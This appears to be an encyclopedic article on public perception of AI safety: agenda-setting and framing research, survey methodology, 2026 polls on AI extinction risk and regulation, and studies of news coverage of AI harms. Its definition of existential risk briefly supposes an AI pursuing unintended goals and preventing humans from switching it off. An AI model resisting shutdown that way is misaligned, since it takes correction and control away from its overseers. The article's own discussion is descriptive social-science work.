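# Public Perception of AI Safety and the Role of Mainstream Media

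## What is public perception of AI safety, and how could the media change it?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm, including harm from systems that escape human control. For example, a company might test whether its chatbot will explain how to build a weapon, and delay the release until the chatbot refuses. Few people follow this work directly, and most hear of it, if at all, from newspapers, television, films, online video and conversation. Public perception of AI safety means what the public knows and thinks about the dangers of AI. Research on it comes mainly from polling, political science and the study of mass communication.

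Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The usual example is a system that becomes more capable than its makers, pursues a goal they did not intend and prevents them from switching it off. Present harms are those that AI causes now or soon, such as job loss, bias, fraud and damage to mental health. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) contrasts abstract warnings of extinction with one such example, the suicide of Adam Raine, which press reports connected with his conversations with an AI chatbot. Some critics argue that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis. Governance covers the laws, standards, audits, treaties and pauses that constrain how people develop and use AI, and it can address either kind of danger.

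### Awareness, concern, salience and support

A headline saying the public is worried about AI can be based on quite different findings. Awareness is whether people have heard of an issue and know something about it. Concern is how worried people tell pollsters they are about a risk. Salience is how high an issue ranks among all the problems people care about. Support for governance is agreement with a specific measure, such as compulsory safety tests before a company releases a new system.

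Carol, an invented poll respondent, runs the office of a plumbing firm. She uses a chatbot to draft letters and once saw a television interview with a scientist who fears that AI will escape human control, so her awareness is fairly high. When a pollster asks her to name the most important problem facing the country, she names rents and then the cost of her mother's care, and AI does not occur to her. Ten minutes later, the pollster asks how much she worries about AI escaping human control, and she answers "very much". She favours a law that requires safety tests but opposes a pause in development, because the firm's new scheduling software saves her an hour a day. These answers are consistent, yet a campaigner could quote one as proof of public alarm and a lobbyist could quote another as proof of indifference.

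Part of the gap between concern and salience comes from how the questions are asked. A question about concern names the risk, and respondents can call it worrying without giving anything up. Questions about salience usually let respondents name the issue themselves. McCombs explains in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media* that researchers commonly use some version of a long-standing question from the polling company Gallup: "What is the most important problem facing this country today?"

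Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. They also report that in June 2025 surveys in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland, the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. They use this low ranking to help argue for mobilising the public, but they also cite earlier surveys with a similar result.

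### Routes from coverage to opinion

Agenda-setting is the effect of media attention on which issues people think are important. It can happen without changing anyone's view of those issues. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

The first empirical test came from McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 American presidential campaign, they randomly selected names from voter registration lists in five precincts of Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and interviewed 100 people who had not yet definitely decided how to vote. They asked which problems the government should concentrate on, regardless of what the politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they sorted the political news in nine sources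 into 15 categories. The sources were four local newspapers, the *New York Times*, *Time*, *Newsweek* and the evening news on NBC and CBS. The correlation between the emphasis in the news and the emphasis in the voters' answers was +.967 for prominent news items and +.979 for minor ones, on a scale from −1 to +1 where +1 means that the two rise and fall exactly together.

They also considered whether voters had picked out the news that suited them. In 18 of 24 comparisons, voters who leaned towards a candidate matched all the news better than they matched the news about their own side, which counts against that explanation.

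The correlations are still less decisive than they look, because they compare voters as a group with news coverage as a whole, over a short list of issues, and do not track individual readers. McCombs and Shaw wrote that the figures did not prove agenda-setting, because voters and journalists might simply have responded to the same events. They answered this objection by arguing that hardly any voters see a presidential campaign at first hand, so even what voters knew about the events came from the media, directly or through other people. This argument is strong for existential risk from AI, which nobody has experienced, but much weaker for job loss or fraud involving AI, which people can encounter directly at work or on the phone.

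Later research supports the general effect but also shows some limits. McCombs counts more than 300 published studies worldwide and reports that most of the correlations were +.50 or higher, though the figure was only +.39 in a 1986 mayoral election in Machida City, Japan. American journalists covered President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky relentlessly, but most of the public did not judge his performance in office by it. McCombs explains such differences by people's "need for orientation", which is high when a subject seems both relevant and uncertain to them. The correlation with television's agenda was +.05 among voters with a low need and +.55 among those with a high need. Many people are uncertain about AI, but they may not see the risk as relevant to themselves.

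Framing means presenting an issue so that some aspects stand out, which can change how people judge it. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, describe two frames that recur in news about new technology. The "social progress" frame presents AI as a way to solve problems and improve life, and the "Pandora's box" frame presents it as something that may get out of control. In news coverage from March to October 2020, they found the first in 55% of the material and the second in 33%. These figures predate ChatGPT and are weak evidence of current coverage. The same frame can support different positions. For example, a story about who controls AI could be used to argue for public funding of research or for a ban on police use of facial recognition.

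Frames and fiction can reinforce each other. Brewer and colleagues describe an earlier American experiment in which support for AI was lowest among participants who were given both the Pandora's box frame and menacing images from science fiction, such as Skynet, the defence system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Such images may work partly through narrative persuasion, in which a story rather than an argument changes people's attitudes. A viewer absorbed in a film may become more fearful without hearing any claim she could dispute.

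Stories often spread through soft news, which consists of programmes, such as talk shows, that focus on entertainment but cover some public affairs. This matters because, as McCombs and Shaw observed, most people who pick up political information make little effort to find it.

People's opinions also depend on elite cues, which are signals from politicians or other leaders they trust about what to think of an issue. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) used a typical cue when they told some Americans that Democrats tend to favour imports of prescription drugs from Canada and that Republicans tend to oppose them. Just naming a party can also affect people's judgements. In two survey experiments in *An Unclear Gap*, Roush and Sood (2026) asked Americans to rate the same small falls in unemployment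 and inflation, naming either President Obama or the Republican Congress in the question. People rated the changes 5 to 10 points lower on a 100-point scale when the question named the party they opposed. If party leaders took clear and opposite positions on AI, coverage of those positions might divide the public even if it contained no new information about the technology.

Media coverage influences some people who never see it. In the 1940s, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues repeatedly interviewed the same voters in an Ohio town during a presidential campaign. His student Elihu Katz recalls in *His Master's Voice* (2022) that the few who changed their minds credited other people as often as radio or newspapers. Katz's *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957) examines the resulting hypothesis that ideas pass "from radio and print to opinion leaders" and from them to less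 active people. Katz and Lazarsfeld then studied housewives in Decatur, Illinois, and traced advice on food, fashion, films and politics from one person to another.

Katz lists several corrections that later research made to the two-step flow hypothesis. There are probably more than two steps, most people both give and receive influence, and influence tends to come from equals rather than superiors. Influential people can also lead the resistance to a new idea. Katz considered it unclear how well the hypothesis applies to social media, since some researchers think trends now begin with bloggers and celebrities, while others think they still begin in the headlines. In either case, someone who has never read an article about AI safety may hold a view of it because a relative listens to podcasts.

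### What polls and experiments can show

Pollsters track public opinion by asking a new sample of people the same question every few months. With sound sampling, repeated polls show how much a country's opinion has changed, but not why. Suppose an AI system disables a hospital's computers, journalists cover the failure for two weeks, and the next poll finds that concern has risen by eight points. The coverage may have frightened people, but so may the failure itself, which patients and their families learned about at the hospital. A senator's speech or bad experiences with chatbots at work could also have contributed. Influence can also run from the public to the press, because editors who compete for readers have reason to print more about a subject that already worries them.

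Asking respondents what they watched does not solve this problem. *Messages Received*, an article on media exposure and political opinion, warns that self-reported exposure can create artificial correlations with people's views. For instance, someone who already fears AI may remember more stories about it.

Researchers can seldom choose at random when a news story appears. King (2019), in slides for a lecture at the University of Minho, lists some substitutes, including a new television tower whose signal a hill blocks for some households. King, Schneer and White (2017) did randomize timing on a small scale in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*. They recruited 48 mostly small American outlets and had groups of them publish articles on randomly assigned dates. Discussion on Twitter in each broad policy area rose by about 62.7% of a day's volume,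 or 13,166 extra posts over the week. Because the dates were random, outside events cannot easily explain the rise. However, the extra posts do not show that people became more worried about a subject or wanted new laws.

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to different messages and compare their answers. Half might read a scientist's warning about extinction while the other half read about gardening. As EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains, random assignment lets researchers treat the difference between the groups as the effect of the message, plus some random noise. But the setting is artificial. Respondents read a text they might otherwise have skipped, usually answer at once, and have nobody with them to dispute it. A survey experiment can therefore show that a message can change answers, but not how much it would change opinion across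 a country, where most people miss it and the rest argue about it.

In a pre-post design, researchers ask the same people the same questions before and after a message. Without a comparison group, this design has the same weakness as repeated polls. Suppose viewers of a documentary move from 52 to 60 on a 100-point scale of concern, but people who watched something else move from 52 to 57 because a scandal about chatbots broke the same week. Without the second group, researchers would attribute all eight points of the viewers' increase to the film, rather than three.

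The strongest studies randomly assign participants to groups and question them before and after exposure to news coverage. In Iyengar, Peters and Kinder's (1982) *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, residents of the New Haven area in Connecticut answered a questionnaire, watched what they believed was the previous evening's news on four successive days, and answered again a day later. For one group, the researchers had added stories about weak American defences to the broadcasts. Defence rose from sixth to second place among eight national problems in that group's rankings, while its place remained stable in the control group. This provides the causal evidence that the Chapel Hill correlations lacked, although the groups had only 13 and 15 people. In a second experiment, stories about pollution and defence raised the importance viewers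 gave those problems, but stories about inflation did not. Viewers had already rated inflation at 18.5 out of 20, so the rating had little room to rise.

Asking twice also makes an experiment more precise, because researchers can adjust for each person's first answer. According to earlier work that Jordan and colleagues cite, a study that asks only afterwards needs about 1,000 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, while one that asks twice needs between 200 and 600. In Jordan and colleagues' own tests on 13,163 American adults, asking twice slightly reduced the measured effects, perhaps because people like to stay consistent. They judged that the gain in precision outweighed this reduction in most cases.

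Participants in any such study may give the answer they think the researcher wants, which is called a demand effect. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for this by telling randomly chosen participants what an experiment was meant to find. Across five surveys with more than 12,000 respondents, the information did not change the results on average. Offering money for the expected answer sometimes did, but not when the researchers pooled all the experiments. A blog post, *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), relays Gaurav Sood's explanation that participants don't oblige researchers because they hardly attend to the survey. If he is right, the same inattention would also make real effects look smaller.

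Mummolo and Peterson's reassurance applies to some study designs better than others. They point out that a participant in a typical survey experiment sees only one version of the message and has to guess what the others contain. Participants don't have to guess when a campaign group shows everyone the same alarming film and asks about AI risk before and after it.

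## What does the public think about AI risk?

The share of Americans who fear that AI will wipe out humanity depends heavily on how pollsters ask. In six polls from 2026, between 27% and 73% considered the danger possible, likely or worrying. Other findings are more consistent. Most Americans want stricter rules for AI, and more see a high risk of hacking or job losses than of extinction. Few count AI among the country's most pressing problems, though the number who do grew quickly in autumn 2026.

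### Why the figures on extinction differ

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, in which 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 63% of them saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Reuters/Ipsos found in the same season that 62% of voters thought AI could get out of control and endanger humankind.

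Three other polls produced much lower figures. In an October Ipsos poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, and 27% considered extinction because of AI likely, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). In a March YouGov poll, 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race.

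| Poll of Americans, 2026 | Subject of the question | Share who saw a danger | Strongest answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | 38% "very concerned" |
| Politico, in The Blaze, September | Size of the risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | 37% "significant" or "almost certain" |
| Reuters/Ipsos, autumn, voters only | Whether AI could get out of control and endanger humankind | 62% | – |
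| YouGov, March | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% | 14% "very concerned" |
| ABC News, October | Size of the risk of human extinction from AI | – | 33% "high risk" |
| Jain, May–June, voters only | Likelihood of human extinction because of AI | 27% | – |

Much of the disagreement between the polls comes from which answers their headline figures combine. Quinnipiac's 73% includes 35% who were only "somewhat concerned", and Politico's 63% includes 26% who saw a "moderate" risk. ABC counted only people who saw a high risk. Without the milder answers, the three polls from September and October range from 33% to 38%. The agreement may be partly luck, since being very concerned about a danger differs from thinking it a high risk. This range is still a better estimate of how many Americans take extinction very seriously than the headline range of 33% to 73%.

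YouGov's March poll does not fit this pattern, because only 14% were very concerned. YouGov named no particular technology and asked about something that "will" happen, a stronger claim than Quinnipiac's "could potentially". The poll also took place six months before a wave of news coverage about AI escaping human control.

The difference between "could" and "likely" matters a great deal when people consider a danger improbable but enormous. Suppose Carol, the office manager at the plumbing firm, puts the chance of extinction at one in twenty. She agrees that AI could endanger humankind, and she may well be very concerned, because extinction would kill everyone she knows. If The Argument's pollsters called, she would tell them that extinction was unlikely. With the same belief throughout, she would count towards the 62% and the 73% but not the 27%.

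Rethink Priorities (2023) pointed out that people who say they are "concerned" about AI causing human extinction may mean that it is probable, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that they actually feel anxious about it. In a YouGov poll from early 2023, 46% of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities then asked 2,444 American adults in April 2023 how much they worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI, and estimated that 72% worried little or not at all.

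Rethink Priorities also asked about specific time frames, and estimated that 9% of American adults thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. YouGov's question set no time limit, and 44% of respondents called extinction very or somewhat likely. Some of them may have been thinking of the distant future.

Asking people how concerned they are about AI can also suggest that the danger is real, so YouGov changed its method in 2023. It first asked how likely AI was to end humanity, then asked only those who had not called this impossible how concerned they were. It also listed AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction, so that respondents would not consider it in isolation.

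How a poll describes AI may change people's answers. When Monmouth University described AI in January 2023 as "computers that can think for themselves", 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later, a Rethink Priorities poll found that 48% did. Rethink Priorities suspected that Monmouth's phrase had made people imagine a hostile machine, but the two polls also differed in sample size and answer options, so the phrase may explain only part of the gap.

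Some respondents probably have no settled view. Rethink Priorities warned of "pseudo-opinions", answers people give pollsters on subjects they have hardly considered. A YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo in October 2025 gives some reason to take that warning seriously. Android Central (2025) reported that most respondents thought AI would destroy humanity one day, but 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. A person could consistently believe both, for instance by expecting people to use fairly limited AI to start a war, but it seems unlikely that so many respondents had reasoned this way.

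### Dangers that worry more people

Extinction came last among the five dangers for which ABC News gave figures. The share of Americans who saw a high risk was 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for the loss of many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, 54% for greater economic inequality, and 33% for extinction. One poll asked about all five in the same way, so differences in wording between pollsters cannot explain the order.

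Americans worry more about people using AI to cause harm than about AI acting alone. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. In a CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more worried that people would use the models to harm others (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

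Work and privacy are the more familiar worries. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports on an April 2026 Fox News poll in which 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy and 13% said it helps. In the same poll, 56% said AI hurts job creation and 21% said it helps.

Poll categories can hide which AI dangers people worry about. In October 2026, the progressive polling project Navigator Research asked Americans to choose their top two concerns about AI. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 44% chose safety and security, compared with 35% each for the economy and society. The safety and security category combined AI threatening humanity with cyberattacks, scams and dangerous weapons, so the 44% may include people who worry about voice-cloning scams but not about catastrophe.

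Many people have both kinds of worry at once. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press (AP) that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said people relate to it. The Los Angeles Times published his remarks in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, which covers an October 2026 poll by AP and the research centre NORC.

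### What people want done

Support for restricting AI varies much less with question wording than belief in extinction does. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% said it was very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Navigator found that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Even among those who said they love the technology, 57% wanted more regulation.

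Respondents can give these answers without giving up much or saying what the guardrails would forbid. Quinnipiac partly dealt with this by asking whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 86% said yes while 9% said no. That is stronger evidence of support than the 91%, although most respondents would not feel slower development as they would a higher tax.

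Opinion is more divided on how much to restrain AI development. In a Politico poll, 48% favoured pausing it, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% did not know. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, while 47% preferred to slow down. Some people who favour a pause when asked a simpler question would probably choose a slowdown if it were offered.

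Respondents to a CBS News poll also preferred slowing AI development to stopping it, but most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Politicians could accurately cite this poll to argue for strict limits on AI or for none.

Americans have little faith in the institutions that would carry out their wishes. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that two-thirds of the 2,064 adults CBS News and YouGov polled on 13–15 May doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. The full results (CBS News, 2026) show that 78% thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, and the same share thought they were trying to replace human workers. Navigator let people pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate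 AI. Independent experts came first with 48%, while 33% chose a new federal agency and 21% chose AI companies.

Many Americans were already dissatisfied with the government's regulation of AI before the September coverage. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 American adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports that about two in three said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the same survey, 42% expected AI's effect on the country over the next decade to be negative, 17% positive, and 32% equally positive and negative.

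### Has concern grown?

The share of people who believe AI could endanger humanity has barely changed. The Reuters/Ipsos figure for voters in autumn 2026 was close to the August 2025 figure. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023, six months after the launch of ChatGPT, 61% of Americans said AI could threaten civilisation, according to The Star's *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). The 2023 question was worded differently, so the results are not directly comparable, but they show no sign of a large rise since then.

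Other worries have increased. The share of Americans worried about the increased use of AI rose slightly in Reuters/Ipsos polls, from 68% in 2023 to 73% in June 2026 (Lange and Rozen, 2026, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*). Fears about work grew much faster. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, 2026). *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers who worry that technology could make their own jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27%, in Gallup polls.

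Demand for rules has also grown. Navigator's 66% for more regulation in October 2026 was six points higher than in December 2025.

Asking what AI "could" do may not measure change well, because someone who briefly considered the idea in 2023 and someone who now worries about it constantly both answer yes. Questions about seriousness can measure this difference, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), on a poll with *The Economist* from 18–21 September, describes growing concern. If both findings are right, people who already believed the risk was real may now take it more seriously, while few others have come to believe it.

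Comparing results from different pollsters can easily produce a false trend. *The Economist* and YouGov found in May 2026 that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). AP-NORC's figure in October was 64%. The lower figure does not show that the public calmed down over the summer, because the organisations draw their samples differently and may have asked the question differently.

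The polls that suggest Americans have turned sharply against AI since 2023 are not directly comparable. Rethink Priorities estimated in April 2023 that 48% of Americans expected more good than harm from AI and 31% expected more harm. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 34% expected more good in their day-to-day lives and 53% expected more harm. The reversal is large enough that opinion may well have worsened, but Rethink Priorities recruited its respondents from an online panel and did not ask specifically about daily life. Quinnipiac's result had hardly changed since March, despite the warnings about AI in September.

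Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable opinion data on AI over long periods is rare. A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) will eventually help fill this gap. The center interviewed people in February and March and interviewed 1,241 of them again in June and July, so it can see which people changed their minds.

### How high AI ranks

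The Argument's poll shows most clearly the gap between believing AI is dangerous and treating it as a priority. Although 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or 25% of all voters, left AI off their list. Jain argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives.

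A year earlier, in June 2025, AI ranked low in a Seismic Foundation survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (Trippenbach et al.). The low ranking therefore does not rest on a small sample or on American politics alone.

In the United States, AI has since become a higher priority for the public. Navigator Research asks people to choose the five issues on which the president and Congress should focus. The share choosing AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, the largest growth of any issue in the survey that year. By October, AI was level with crime and taxes but still behind inflation and living costs (61%), jobs and the economy (44%), and healthcare (41%).

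The timing fits agenda-setting, because the share rose four points in the eight months before September and ten points in the next two months. But the events behind the September news may also have alarmed people directly. The figures also depend on how many issues respondents can choose. People choosing five can include a lesser worry that they would probably leave out if they could choose only two, so comparing Navigator's 21% with The Argument's 6% does not show how much salience rose between June and October.

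AI was not the leading issue in the 2026 midterm elections. Saad (2026) reported on 29 October in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that voters' main priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war. Government and the economy were also prominent among the 2026 answers to Gallup's long-running question about the most important problem.

That series also shows how quickly a single event can change an issue's rank. A month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, 46% of Americans called terrorism the top problem, and in August 2026 less than 1% did, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026). Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed The Argument's poll with Jain, feared that only a crisis would make AI salient to the public.

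Headlines about fear can make AI seem more prominent in people's minds than it is. Chapman University's annual Survey of American Fears questioned 1,221 adults on 7–21 April 2026. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that fear of AI harming the political process came third, at 51.9%, and fear of it harming the economy came seventh, at 49.7%. Corruption among government officials came first, at 61.1%. This was AI's first appearance in the top ten, but it was also the first time the researchers had asked about AI, so the ranking can't show whether fear has risen.

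The exact ranks are also uncertain. Rzeczpospolita's *Nowy strach Amerykanów. AI znalazła się tuż obok widma wojny światowej* gives the margin of error as 3.79 points, which makes the order from third to tenth place hard to determine. For example, 51.9% feared AI's effect on politics, and 51.8% feared that a loved one would become seriously ill. Chapman's respondents also said how afraid they were of each thing without having to choose between them, so their answers measure concern rather than salience.

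### Party, sex, age and income

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans, but most people in both parties want more regulation.

| American opinion, 2026 | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risks are very serious, September (YouGov) | 53% | 45% | 29% |
| High risk of human extinction, October (ABC News) | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| AI is bad for society, October (ABC News) | 63% | 58% | 47% |
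| More anxious than hopeful, October (Navigator Research) | 46% | 39% | 34% |
| Want more regulation, October (Navigator Research) | 74% | 56% | 61% |
| Government has done too little, February–March (ScienceBlog) | 77% | – | 53% |

The gaps between Democrats and Republicans in these polls range from 12 to 24 points. ScienceBlog describes agreement on regulation as roughly equal across the parties, but a 24-point gap is too large for that. CBS News concluded in September that views did not closely follow partisanship, and Politico's results partly support this. Among supporters of each main candidate in the 2024 presidential election, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but 58% on the left and 44% on the right favoured a pause.

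The partisan gap may be modest partly because the public doesn't yet see either party as clearly better on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Donald Trump on various issues, 24% said the two would have done about the same on AI, compared with 7% on immigration. But the partisan gap on that question was still 65 points for AI, against 75 for immigration, so people readily take sides when a question names politicians.

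Statements by political leaders could therefore widen the divide. By October 2026, President Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax" and opposed slowing its development, while Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. But the table covers only a few months of polling, so it cannot show whether the parties are moving apart.

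Differences between women and men are about as large as those between the parties. Navigator found that 45% of women were more anxious than hopeful about AI and 21% were more hopeful, while men split almost evenly, at 34% and 35%. Among parents, 46% of mothers were more anxious and 21% were more hopeful, compared with 29% and 37% of fathers. Seismic's five-country survey also found more concern among women. Belief in very powerful AI does not explain women's greater caution, since Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that women were more supportive of a pause than men but less likely to expect AI to become more intelligent than people.

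How opinions about AI differ by age depends on the question. In the ABC poll, 65% of Americans under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 or older, and AP-NORC also found that people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60. But in May, CBS News found that younger people were somewhat less likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, younger people were more likely to expect extinction, but the oldest group was the most supportive of a pause.

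People with lower incomes seem to worry more about AI partly because they feel less financially secure. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people in the lower income groups of the five countries were substantially more concerned about the negative effects of AI. In the United States, Navigator found that 49% of people who were uneasy about their own finances or the economy were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29% of those who felt confident. But in ABC's poll, similar majorities at every income level saw a high risk that AI would increase inequality.

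People who use AI regularly are less worried about it. In Navigator's poll, 26% of frequent users were more anxious than hopeful, compared with 58% of those who rarely or never used it. The Chapman survey showed a smaller gap, with 46% of weekly users and 55% of non-users afraid of what AI could do to politics. Using a chatbot may reassure people, but people who dislike AI may also avoid using it. Education also complicates the comparison, since half of college graduates in a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll said they used AI regularly, compared with 34% of people without degrees.

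### Outside the United States

Americans are more worried about AI than people in much of the world. In *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, Diego-Rosell (2026) reported in September that optimism outweighed concern across the 37 countries in a Gallup survey, although worry was high in Western countries. Consistent with this, just 31% of respondents to the Seismic Foundation's survey, which covered only the United States and four European countries, were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

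Fear of losing control of AI extends beyond the West. In an online survey on 3–6 November 2026, the popular science outlet Naked Science and the polling group Russian Field asked 1,800 Russian adults whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), 18% called the fears definitely justified, 41% probably justified and 31% exaggerated.

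In Russia, the share of people who considered fears of AI justified rose from 49% of those under 30 to 68% of those over 60. In the American polls of October, the young were mostly more negative about AI than older people. The Russian question asked people to choose between two views of a fear that others already held, so its 59% cannot be compared directly with the American figures. A respondent who never thinks about AI could still consider other people's fears justified.

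## How do newspapers and broadcasters cover AI risk?

Between 2022 and 2024, English-language news outlets wrote far more about AI taking jobs, deceiving people and violating privacy than about AI ending humanity. In September 2026, warnings of extinction were headline news for several weeks. The main counts of coverage end before then, so most of the evidence about those weeks comes from columnists and essayists, many of whom disliked the coverage.

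### Which dangers make the news

Researchers measure coverage with content analysis, which means sorting many articles into categories by fixed rules and counting the articles in each. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) uses a sample of 42,853 English-language online articles from January 2022 to October 2024. The researchers searched for 41 terms, such as "chatbot" and "facial recognition", and kept articles from national news outlets. The sample covers 168 outlets in 27 countries, and 43% of the articles are American.

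The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to summarise each harm in an article in one sentence. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these summaries by hand, and GPT-4o then sorted the rest into the same categories. The table gives the share of articles that covered each kind of harm, out of the 16,312 that mentioned any harm. One article can count in several rows.

| Kind of harm | Examples | All six regions | North America | Europe |
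|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, deception, election interference | 50.6% | 50.9% | 52.2% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% | 32.9% | 34.3% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, emotional harm | 14.2% | 14.1% | 16.0% |
| Content safety | Hate speech, sexual images of real people | 8.3% | 7.6% | 11.5% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control | 7.2% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
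| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% | – | – |

In North America, 6.7% of the articles in which GPT-4o found a harm covered existential risk, and 50.9% covered societal risks. GPT-4o found no harm in most of the AI articles, so existential risk made up a smaller share of the full collection, just under 3%, or about 1,180 articles across the six regions. Allaham and colleagues saw little evidence that journalists had adopted a doomsday story, and thought journalists were more interested in tangible harms.

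Coverage varied somewhat with an outlet's politics. Worldwide, 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets covered existential risk, compared with 6.8% from left-leaning ones. Right-leaning outlets covered environmental harm less often, in 0.7% of articles compared with 2.4%.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study by the same three researchers, covered the same period but looked more closely at politics. It compared the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. GPT-4o again summarised the harms, this time from 12,385 articles, and sorted them into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 44.6% of articles in South Africa, 37.3% in the United States and 25.1% in Israel. In the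 United Kingdom, the most common subject was misuse of AI by malicious people, at 38.0%.

Among American outlets, right-leaning ones wrote the most about malicious use (43.1% of their articles, compared with 36.2% for left-leaning ones) and about discrimination and toxic content (36.1% compared with 24.9%). But the two sides often had opposite complaints. On malicious use, right-leaning outlets wrote about the government making AI "woke", while left-leaning outlets wrote about AI spreading far-right conspiracy theories. On discrimination, right-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots biased against conservatives, while left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that reject applicants of colour.

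When covering the safety of AI systems, right-leaning outlets concentrated on AI that could cause extinction or escape human control, while left-leaning outlets focused on chatbots whose guardrails users can easily break. Both groups of readers might tell a pollster they want stricter rules for AI but have quite different rules in mind. These examples come from a fairly small group, however, because strongly right-leaning outlets supplied only 5.8% of the American articles, or about 460.

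### Coverage before and after ChatGPT

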